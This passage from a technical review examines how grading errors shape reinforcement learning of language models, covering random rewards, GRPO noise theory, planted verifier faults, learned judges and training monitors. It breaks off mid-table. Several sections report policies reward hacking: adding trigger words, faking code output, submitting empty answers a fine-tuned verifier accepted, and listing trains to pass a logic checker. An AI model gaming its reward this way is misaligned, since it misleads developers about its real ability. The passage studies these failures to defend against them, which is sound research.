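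Averaged over the benchmarks, making 10% of the labels wrong lowered scores by 1.5 points, and making all of them wrong lowered scores by 9.8. This suggests that if an audit of a nearly exact checker finds that at most 3% of accepted examples are wrong, label errors are unlikely to be the main reason the model failed to improve at all. But the figures come from reinforcement learning on one 7-billion-parameter model. One of the three benchmarks, drawn from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, has only 60 problems, so a 10-point difference there is about six problems.

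Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set in which models translate questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. They corrected the errors, with a second person verifying each correction, and trained five models of 32 billion to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples. This comparison is close to the matched test in the fifth check, because both sets began with the same 600 examples. It also shows that the harm isn't limited to artificial errors or small models.

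### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve even when its rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so improvement doesn't prove that the labels are right. If a coin toss decides whether each output gets a reward of 1 or 0, the reward doesn't depend on the answer, and every output has an expected advantage of zero. Yet Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards.

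Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation involves GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose the rule stops rewarding a token once an update has raised its probability by 20%, and stops penalizing it once the update has lowered its probability by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both limits, 0.12 and 0.08. Random rewards could therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes its reasoning as computer code, which may help with mathematics.

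*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains mainly to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have memorized, only correct rewards gave consistent gains.

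Contamination fits two other results that Gupta and Joshi report. The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer contest, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Contamination is also compatible with the clipping explanation, since a model already tends to give the answers it has memorized. But another study found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping effect was too small to provide a learning signal. It argues instead that stronger models can benefit from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes another view, that the gains come from details of the training algorithm and the evaluation. This view is based on experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement and even did harm. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the question remains open.

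The random numbers in Zhu and Kang's experiment were a different kind of noise from coin-toss rewards, so the harm they caused doesn't settle the dispute. Zhu and Kang used the numbers as answer labels, so an output earned a reward only if it gave a particular wrong number. Unlike a coin toss, which favors no answer, this reward could teach the model to give bad answers.

Whichever explanation is right, a developer needs to compare the score after training on verified labels with the scores after training on other labels, as Zhang and colleagues did, and not only with the untrained model's score. Gupta and Joshi recommend including runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, using more than one model family, and testing on problems published after the models' training data was collected. In the MATH-500 experiment, the run with true rewards beat the one with random rewards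 by 7.7 points, which is better evidence that the labels helped than the full 29.1-point gain.

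## Scoring outputs during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the grades its outputs receive, so a grading error that is rare at the start of training can become common. A filter, by contrast, grades a fixed set of outputs once.

Suppose a policy uses a trick in 1% of its attempts at a set of hard problems, and the grader always accepts the trick but accepts only 20% of honest attempts. After one round of filtering, about 5% of the kept examples would contain the trick, and a developer could find it by reading them. If the developer retrains the policy after every round, and each approach grows in proportion to how often it passes, the trick's share of attempts rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and then 86% over four rounds. This calculation exaggerates the speed, because honest attempts would also improve with training. But a policy can often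 learn a trick that always passes sooner than it can learn to solve hard problems.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that shows this kind of growth. Six models first learned from a teacher's traces, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Their hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of outputs, and their true performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all.

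### Random errors in theory

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how grading errors affect GRPO. They treat every output to a prompt as either good or bad. Let *p* be the share of bad outputs, α the grader's false-positive rate and β its false-negative rate. Youden's index J is 1 − α − β, as before.

The grader accepts a share 1 − β of the good outputs and a share α of the bad ones, so the average reward is

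$$q = (1-\beta)(1-p) + \alpha p = 1 - \beta - Jp$$

Each reward is 0 or 1, which makes the standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the average reward from each output's reward and divides by σ. The average advantages are therefore

$$A_{\text{good}} = \frac{(1-\beta) - q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{\alpha - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between good and bad outputs:

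$$A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Suppose half the outputs are bad, and the grader has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. Good outputs then earn an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.1, so the difference, J, is 0.7. The average reward overall is 0.45 and its standard deviation, σ, is about 0.497, so the normalized gap, J/σ, is about 1.41. A perfect grader would have a J of 1, a σ of 0.5 and a gap of 2, so the model learns about 70% as fast with the faulty grader.

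The gap determines how the share of bad outputs changes over time:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate. Everything else on the right is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction of change. If J is above 0, bad outputs become rarer and the policy learns. If J is 0, the rewards give no consistent direction and the policy drifts. If J is below 0, bad outputs get higher advantages than good ones and accuracy collapses.

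A policy can learn at different speeds from two graders with the same J, because σ depends on the kind of error the grader makes and on how good the policy is. The table gives the advantage gap for three graders.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Perfect grader | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
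| 5% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 2.05 |

False positives do more harm when most outputs are bad, while false negatives do more harm when most are good. A grader with either fault falls furthest behind a perfect one when nearly all outputs are bad or nearly all are good. This fits what the ZAYA1-8B developers experienced when scores on a task were close to the maximum.

Rad and colleagues summarize their result as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, grading errors slow the policy's learning but don't change its final result. The delay can be long. With a perfect grader, the share of bad outputs eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, so cutting it to a quarter takes twice as much training. With any false negatives, it falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so the same cut takes four times as much training.

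### What the theory assumes

The main assumption is that the probability of a grading error depends only on whether the output is good or bad. A grader that rejects a random 20% of correct answers satisfies this assumption. A grader that rejects every correct answer in a certain notation doesn't, even if 20% of correct answers use that notation, because its errors depend on the notation. The policy can learn to avoid these errors by using another notation.

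The policy must also produce some good outputs at the start. If *p* is exactly 1, the formula gives no change, as with a task the policy never solves. The basic formula also omits GRPO's clipping rule and its penalty for drifting from the reference copy. According to Gupta and Joshi, a policy trained with the penalty settles at a level that depends on J, so further training may not close the gap to a perfect grader.

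The error rates can change during training, so the formula gives the direction of learning only at a given moment. A developer who measured J before training therefore knows only the initial direction.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and flipping verdicts at random. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the runs covered only two passes over the data, and noise lowered the final scores. Gupta and Joshi report 20.8% accuracy with clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. The model fails about four problems in five, which puts it in the upper part of the table above, where false positives should do more harm.

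### Random flips in practice

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a larger set of experiments with random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on the MBPP exercises, using the share of tests passed as the reward. In the main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a group of outputs, so that the worst program in the group appeared best.

The model trained on clean results scored 89.0% late in training. Inverting the results for up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point, inverting 30% lowered it by 2.0 points, and inverting 40% lowered it much more. These estimates are rough because each setting had three to six runs, and at 20% the 95% interval extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

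The model still learns despite so many inversions because the average training signal keeps the correct sign. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if a share *f* of groups is inverted, the average advantage is (1 − f) − f, or 1 − 2f, times the correct one. When 30% of groups are inverted, the policy still gets 40% of the correct signal on average.

At the same error rate, scattered errors lowered the score more than errors that inverted whole groups. With clean rewards, the final score at a fixed point in training was 88.4%. Inverting 10% of whole groups gave 88.3%, inverting all the test results of 10% of individual outputs gave 86.3%, and inverting 10% of individual test results gave 85.2%. An inverted group still separates the good programs from the bad ones, though with the sign reversed, while scattered flips make the comparison that GRPO depends on less clear.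 Each setting with scattered flips had only two runs.

These experiments also made learning easier in one respect. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips every time an exercise came up, so no wrong program was reliably rewarded, whereas a real test suite can reward the same wrong program every time.

The share of flipped rewards that training can tolerate also depends on the policy model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics training in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a 30% flip rate, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

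### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in an exact verifier to study errors that depend on an output's content. The task, from Reasoning Gym, was to compute sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO and compared the faulty reward with the correct one throughout.

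| Planted error | What the policy learned to do | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Nothing specific to the errors | Delay |
| Reject correct answers in one common format | Avoid the format | Delay |
| Accept wrong answers close to the right one | Settle for approximate answers | Plateau |
| Accept anything with a certain polite opening word | Add the word and keep doing the arithmetic | Plateau |
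| Accept anything that names a certain programming language | Write code-like text and make up the result | Collapse |

Random errors mostly had the effect the theory predicts, although OLMo ended with a lower score when the grader randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting correct answers in one format only delayed learning, because the policy could switch to another format. In one run, the verifier rejected correct answers in English, and the policy began answering in Chinese, which restored the reward but is a change few developers would want.

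False positives rewarded the policy for exploiting the verifier's errors. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50, and J in the formula fell to about zero. Nearly every output then earned full reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from and learning stopped.

Gupta and Joshi report that clean training reached an accuracy of 85.6%, while training with the polite word plateaued at 64.3% and training with the programming language's name collapsed to 0.6%. Writing the polite word didn't interfere with the arithmetic that followed. The language's name led the model to pretend to run code and invent the output, so training on it undid the model's arithmetic skill.

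The J analysis can't describe the collapse. With either keyword, the verifier still accepted every correct answer, so J could never fall below zero and the formula would never predict a decline. The formula assumes the policy can switch freely between good and bad outputs. A policy can't produce correct answers at will, but it can change its style of answer, and training will move it toward a style that always earns the reward even if nearly all of its answers are wrong.

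The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly, since accuracy could collapse even when the false-positive rate started very low. Egashira and colleagues also compared verifiers that accepted wrong answers symmetrically around the true value with ones that accepted them asymmetrically. An asymmetric pattern could cause collapse where the symmetric one caused only a plateau, even though the symmetric one accepted more wrong answers. A likely reason is that a policy with imprecise arithmetic does best by aiming for the middle of the accepted range. The middle is the true value only if the range is symmetric, so an asymmetric range trains the policy to aim for a wrong answer.

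According to Gupta and Joshi, the product of two quantities predicted the damage: how often the untrained model already produced the trigger, and the average advantage of outputs that contained it. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger's advantage was too small. A developer can measure both quantities before training, but only for triggers someone has already thought of.

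### Wrong programs that leaky tests accept

The errors in real test suites don't always behave like planted keywords. Zhang, whose audit of the MBPP tests appears above, also ran a controlled comparison of how those tests affect training. One set of runs used the original tests as the reward, and the other used the extended tests. Both used the same 250 exercises and five random seeds, and ran for 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang specified the main analyses in advance.

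The original tests were weak and inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, which made it a bad measure of progress, but they did little harm to the policy. On held-out exercises, the model trained on the original tests ended 0.20 points behind the one trained on the extended tests, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. For two other model families, the gap also stayed within the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance.

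One explanation is that the policy never learned to exploit the verifier's errors. The share of false positives stayed level from the first steps of training, even when Zhang doubled the length of the run. The untrained models wrote the same wrong programs. The largest group of false positives contained 55 different wrong programs, and none looked like an attempt to cheat.

A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise usually fails on others, whereas a keyword works on every problem. This limits how much a policy can gain from a weak test suite by changing its general behavior. But Zhang's models were small and the exercises were short. A more capable model on longer tasks might find a strategy that helps it pass many weak suites, such as handling only the common cases. Zhang makes no claim about that setting.

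### A better classifier and a worse reward

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of rules and learned graders as rewards in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They first measured how well each kind classified a fixed set of 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics data sets. They labeled the answers with GPT-4o, whose labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

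Three widely used rule checkers had a precision above 99%. They accepted an average of 86% of correct answers, but only 78% on the hardest of the four data sets. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Improving the policy can therefore make a rule checker less accurate, even if the policy never exploits it.

To recover the missed answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier in which a small language model rechecks answers that the rules reject. With the rules alone as the reward, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%. With the hybrid, the score reached 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. The hybrid's advantage grew to 3.6 points on general science questions, where one rule-based checker accepted only 47% of correct answers.

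The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to verify answers better. They measured each verifier's precision and recall (the share of correct answers accepted) on the answers that the rules had rejected, which are mostly awkward cases. They also tested each verifier on deliberately bad answers, such as meaningless text or text meant to sway it.

| Learned verifier | Precision | Recall | Success rate of the best of six attacks | Used as a reward |
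|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, not trained to verify | 68% | 49% | 25.5% | No exploitation found |
| The same model after training to verify | 73% | 62% | 35.0% | Exploited from about step 450 |
| xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without reasoning first | 90% | 78% | 1.1% | No exploitation found |

The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original on both measures. As a reward, it seemed to work until about step 450. The training reward then rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell, because the policy had learned to submit answers with no content that the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from rules alone, and the run eventually collapsed. On another set of training problems, the run with the fine-tuned verifier ended at 55.5%, while the comparison run reached 58.7%.

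Accuracy on a fixed set of answers couldn't reveal this weakness, because ordinary answers don't contain the attacks. Another trained verifier, general-verifier, had the highest recall at 86%, with a precision of 90%, but one kind of attack succeeded against it 28.5% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 1.2% of the bad answers across all the attacks, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

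The untrained verifier was also easy to fool, but the policy never learned to fool it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the exploits. Developers can't assume that a stronger policy trained with the same verifier would also miss them.

xVerify's resistance may come from its design. A verifier that reasons in writing before it decides can be led astray by text in the answer, while xVerify outputs only its decision. During training, its reward stayed within 0.4 points of GPT-4o's assessment. This supports choosing direct classifiers when a learned component is necessary, though the evidence is one training run with one verifier. The comparison also treats GPT-4o as the truth, and GPT-4o is a learned grader that a stronger policy might fool as well.

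### A program that models gamed

A checker with no learned part can have the same problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examines the logic benchmark mentioned earlier, in which models passed the checker without working out a rule. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker runs the submitted rule and tests whether it labels every train in the puzzle correctly. A list of the eastbound trains also passes, although it would be useless for labelling any other train.

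To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and ran the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Both checks are deterministic programs that give correct results for what they test.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-mini gave no shortcut answers at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Most of these were on the hardest puzzles. Models trained without reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards gave none. This comparison can't establish that the training caused the shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained some of them.

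A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the stricter check with new names. In the first run, the two checks gave similar scores until about step 250. The original reward then kept rising while the score under the stricter check leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. In the second run, the scores stayed together throughout, so changing what the program tested was enough to remove the shortcut.

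This evidence comes from one kind of puzzle and one pair of runs, but it shows that a programmatic reward is safe only to the extent that it tests what the designer wants. The problem took 250 steps to appear, so a short trial run would have shown two identical curves.

A policy can drift in harmless ways for the same reason. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with a checker that looked for a boxed answer and otherwise took the last number in the text. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers because the checker didn't require it. A checker that accepted only boxed answers prevented this without lowering accuracy. The drift matters when a developer later tests the model with software that reads only boxed answers.

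### Good enough or destructive

At low error rates, the results of Plesner and colleagues and of Zhu and Kang are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough in their title, while Zhu and Kang, whose experiments with wrong labels appear in the previous section, call noisy data destructive in theirs. Scores on Python exercises fell by less than a point when Plesner and colleagues inverted 10% of groups, and mathematics scores fell by 1.5 points when Zhu and Kang made 10% of labels wrong.

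The larger losses come from wrong labels, which stay wrong each time a problem comes up. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the rewards for a group, the same exercise probably had correct rewards the next time. With a wrong label, every correct answer fails and a particular wrong answer passes, so J is always below zero for that problem. What the policy learns from other problems can outweigh this if most of their labels are right, but not if all the labels are wrong.

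Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from 58 studies that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower the final score when training length is fixed. Errors tied to particular problems, such as wrong labels and leaky tests, either reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. False positives that the policy can reliably produce cause plateaus and collapses, sometimes even when they are rare at first.

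The same distinction explains why Huang and colleagues' rule checker was the safer reward despite missing 14% of correct answers. Its errors were mostly false negatives, which withhold a reward but don't reward bad behavior. The fine-tuned verifier missed fewer correct answers, but it could be made to accept the same wrong output on any problem. A developer choosing between two graders should therefore test whether one wrong output can pass on many different problems before comparing their average accuracy.

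Most of this evidence comes from small models and short tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Only seven studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. More capable policies will probably find more of these false positives, so a given grader could do more harm than in these experiments.

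### What to monitor during training

A successful exploit raises the training reward, so a developer needs to score a sample of the policy's current outputs a second time with a more reliable grader. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 training prompts at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the responses. Helff and colleagues used a stricter program. People, extended tests or a slower verifier could also provide the second score.

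If *c* is the share of outputs that are correct, the reward exceeds the true accuracy by

$$\text{gap} = \alpha(1-c) - \beta c$$

A widening gap usually means that false positives are growing. A grader can be inaccurate even when the gap is zero, because the two kinds of error can cancel. If 60% of outputs are correct, a grader with 15% false positives and 10% false negatives wrongly accepts 6% of all outputs and wrongly rejects another 6%, so the reward is still 60%. The developer has to estimate the two error rates separately, using samples of accepted and rejected outputs as in the audits described earlier.

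A small sample delays the warning. If the reward and the second score disagree on 5% of 1,000 outputs, the standard error of the gap is about 0.7 percentage points, so a gap of 2 points would stand out but a gap of half a point would not. It therefore helps to also read the outputs on which the two scores disagree. If wrong outputs pass on many unrelated problems and share the same opening, length or format, that suggests the policy has found a trigger.

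The second score should come from a different kind of grader where possible, since two similar models may make the same mistakes. The developer also has to keep this score out of the reward. Once the policy trains on it, it is no longer an independent measure, and the policy can learn to exploit it too.

Other records help detect problems that a single average hides. Plesner and colleagues found that inverting the rewards for 40% of groups lowered the share of exercises solved in one attempt from 81.4% to 75.6%, but didn't lower the share solved within 16 attempts. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both measures, along with the best and final checkpoints, results from several random seeds, and the share of outputs that the grader fails to process. They also caution against treating varied outputs from the policy as a sign that training is going well.

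When the scores diverge, occasional correct rewards may not be enough to repair the policy. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with an exact one. When they used the exact verifier every 10 steps, training that had previously plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. It is probably safer to stop the run, fix the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the trigger became common. The developer has to save checkpoints often enough to have one from before that point, and can find where the exploit began by rescoring the checkpoints' outputs with the corrected grader.

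## Using a learned grader alone

Scoring outputs a second time is useful only if the developer has a more reliable grader. No program can compute the quality of a reply to a worried patient, a long research report, a short story or a judgment about which experiment to run next. A program can count a report's words or test its links, but people or models have to assess the rest. The next section covers adding such program-run checks to a judge.

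A developer who has only a learned grader can't tell from its scores whether the grader, the data or the training is at fault. Expert labels can settle this, but they take a long time to produce. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) required about 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 recordings of agents using computers.

A developer in this position can still reduce the risk. The developer usually writes criteria with experts, supplies reference answers where possible, chooses a kind of grader, and compares its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the current policy's outputs. The developer also keeps a different grader out of training, limits the number of training steps, and stops early if the two graders' scores diverge.

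### Fitting a preference reward model

A preference reward model learns to give each response a score *r* from pairs in which one response is marked as better. The standard method assumes that the probability of someone preferring response *w* to response *l* depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(w \text{ preferred to } l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

The loss for a pair in which the annotator preferred *w* is

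$$L = -\ln P(w \text{ preferred to } l)$$

Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator instead preferred the response that scores 1, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the model more.

Adding 5 to the scores of both responses in a comparison leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 doesn't show that a response is correct or even adequate. A fixed cutoff for filtering may therefore be strict on one prompt and lenient on another.

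The reward model also learns the annotators' habits. If they choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the longer response scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and annotator biases as features that preference reward models tend to overfit.

### Why optimizing hard lowers quality

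A small bias in a reward model can make responses much worse when a policy optimizes against it. In an invented example, the true quality of a response with *n* paragraphs is n − n²/16, which peaks at eight paragraphs. The reward model was trained only on responses with one to five paragraphs, where longer was always better, so it learned a score that rises linearly with length.

| Paragraphs | True quality | Reward model's score |
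|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 10.3 |

A policy trained to maximize a reward model's score improves at first, then keeps adding paragraphs until its responses are worthless. The reward model scores the responses in its training data almost correctly, but reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses unlike them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one model's score as the true score and trained reward models on that model's preferences, then compared the true score with the reward models' scores as optimization continued. According to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the true score rose and then fell.

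Later researchers tried combining several reward models, averaging their weights, or separating the part of the score that reflects length. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. More recent experiments have found the same rise and fall when the grader is a prompted judge, with or without a rubric.

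### Criteria and reference answers

A judge can score a response as a whole or mark it against a rubric written for that prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They wanted the criteria to reflect expert knowledge, cover common mistakes as well as good qualities, differ in weight, and make sense individually.

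In one version, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion *k*, giving a mark *s* of 1 or 0. With weights *w*, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a patient asks about combining a new painkiller with a prescribed drug, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind. A response that explains everything well but wrongly tells the patient to stop the prescribed drug misses only the pitfall criterion, so it scores 2.0 out of 2.9, or 0.69. A developer who considers that mistake disqualifying has to give the pitfall criterion a much larger weight or set the whole reward to zero when a response fails it.

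In the version that did best overall, the judge reads the rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used this version to compare ways of writing rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on another 1,000 prompts.

| Training signal | Use of reference answers | HealthBench score |
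|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | The model copies them | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | None | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score | The judge sees them | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model | None | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a language model | The rubric's writer sees them | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | Not needed | 34.8% |

Reference answers alone raised the judge's unaided score by 7.8 points, rubrics alone raised it by 8.1, and the two together raised it by 12. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, so a developer may be able to save experts' time by asking them only for answers and having a model turn those into criteria. In a separate comparison, criteria written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria used for every prompt.

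HealthBench scores also come from a judge with a rubric, so they may favor models trained with the same kind of judge. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the trained models. GPQA-Diamond is a more independent test because its difficult science questions are multiple choice with an answer key. Rubric training beat training on a judge's unaided score there by up to 7% in relative terms.

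Reference answers also help the judge directly. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, half of them correct and each labeled by at least two people. Qwen3-32B graded 95.8% correctly when it saw the reference answer and 78.9% when it didn't. Random guessing would score 50%, so losing the reference removed more than a third of Qwen3-32B's advantage over chance. Most of the other judges lost 5 to 19 points without the reference.

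Some questions have short answers that either match the reference or don't. A reference for an essay or a piece of advice is only one of many good responses, and a grader that follows it too closely will reject the others. A rubric based on several references may prevent some of these mistaken rejections.

### Comparing the judge with experts

As in the audits described earlier, the developer should test the judge on the current policy's outputs, but with labels from experts. For a rubric judge, the experts should mark each criterion separately, because errors on different criteria can cancel and make the overall score look right.

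*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three frontier models instead of experts. GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. Those of a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched on 92.1% in both subjects.

The paper also reports 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for GPT-4o-mini on the medical criteria. These figures and the 82.9% agreement add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts, not of the unmet or met criteria. If responses actually met 30% of the criteria, the false-positive rate would be 10.3/70, or about 15%, and the false-negative rate would be 6.8/30, or about 23%. Youden's index would then be about 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.82 for GPT-OSS-120B.

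The panel itself makes mistakes. Its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts in other studies agreed with one another. The panel is therefore a reasonable substitute for a second expert, but it can't reveal errors that all three models share.

Cases where judges disagree are a harder test. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of 18 judges on the harder half of disputed rubric items. The judges' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on met and unmet criteria, ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

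### Judging agents that use computers

Long computer-use tasks are especially hard to judge because the judge has to work out from screenshots and text whether the agent finished the job. In *OSReward*, three people independently labeled each recording, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Sun and colleagues then tested 27 judges.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of the recordings, but on only 69.7% of a subset of 284 hard ones. The agent had failed in about 70% of the hard cases, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have scored about the same. Claude Opus 4.8 had some ability to tell successes from failures in these cases, recognizing about 70% of each, but it was wrong far too often to label them unaided.

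Overall, the judges wrongly accepted three times as many runs as they wrongly rejected. The most common error was accepting an incomplete task, often after the agent had claimed to finish it. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered the judges' accuracy by an average of 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of their verdicts. Changing the number or choice of screenshots changed only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge on the same input did. This suggests that judges rely heavily on the agent's account. A policy trained with such a judge could probably earn more reward by sounding more confident, although Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of this kind.

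Even the best judge would make a poor filter for difficult tasks. It accepted 91.1% of successful runs and 11.1% of failed ones. If an agent succeeds in 43% of its runs, as in the full benchmark, about 86% of the accepted runs are real successes. If the agent succeeds in only 10%, that share falls to about 48%.

Combining judges didn't help much, because they tended to fail on the same recordings. A majority vote among the top three was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate study in which nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

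Cost also limits the use of learned graders. Grading the whole benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or roughly 10 cents per run. At that price, grading as many outputs as the DeepSeek-R1 run described earlier would cost about $520,000.

### Filtering with a learned grader

A more accurate judge can produce a better training set. Yan and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem in two mathematics training sets, filtered them with three judges that saw the reference answers, and fine-tuned a model on each filtered set. The solutions accepted by Qwen3-4B, which was 92% accurate on *VerifyBench*, produced a better model than those accepted by Llama-3.1-8B, which was 73% accurate. The trained models were tested on mathematics problems with answer keys, so their scores didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

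Gupta and Joshi report a rough threshold from the later, published version of *VerifyBench*. Judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The threshold could be quite different for other tasks, since it depends on how often the policy is right and which errors the judge makes.

Sun and colleagues had several strong judges grade each of a large set of agent recordings, and kept a recording only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous. About 85% of the recordings passed. They then trained two smaller judges on the strong judges' written reasoning and verdicts. The larger one, OS-Shepherd-35B, was right on 85.6% of the benchmark's human-labeled recordings and 62.7% of the hard ones, at a small fraction of the frontier judges' cost.

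This filter removes cases the judges disagreed on, but it keeps any mistake they all made. It also makes the training set easier, which may help explain why the new judge still did poorly on hard cases. A developer who trains a policy on data filtered this way should have people label a sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones.

### Weak and strong judges during training

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the effects of training a policy against a weak and a strong rubric judge. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge now counted as met but hadn't at the previous checkpoint. They called one of these new judgments wrong if all three models on a panel rejected it.

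| Subject | Training judge | Wrong share of new credit |
|---|---|---|
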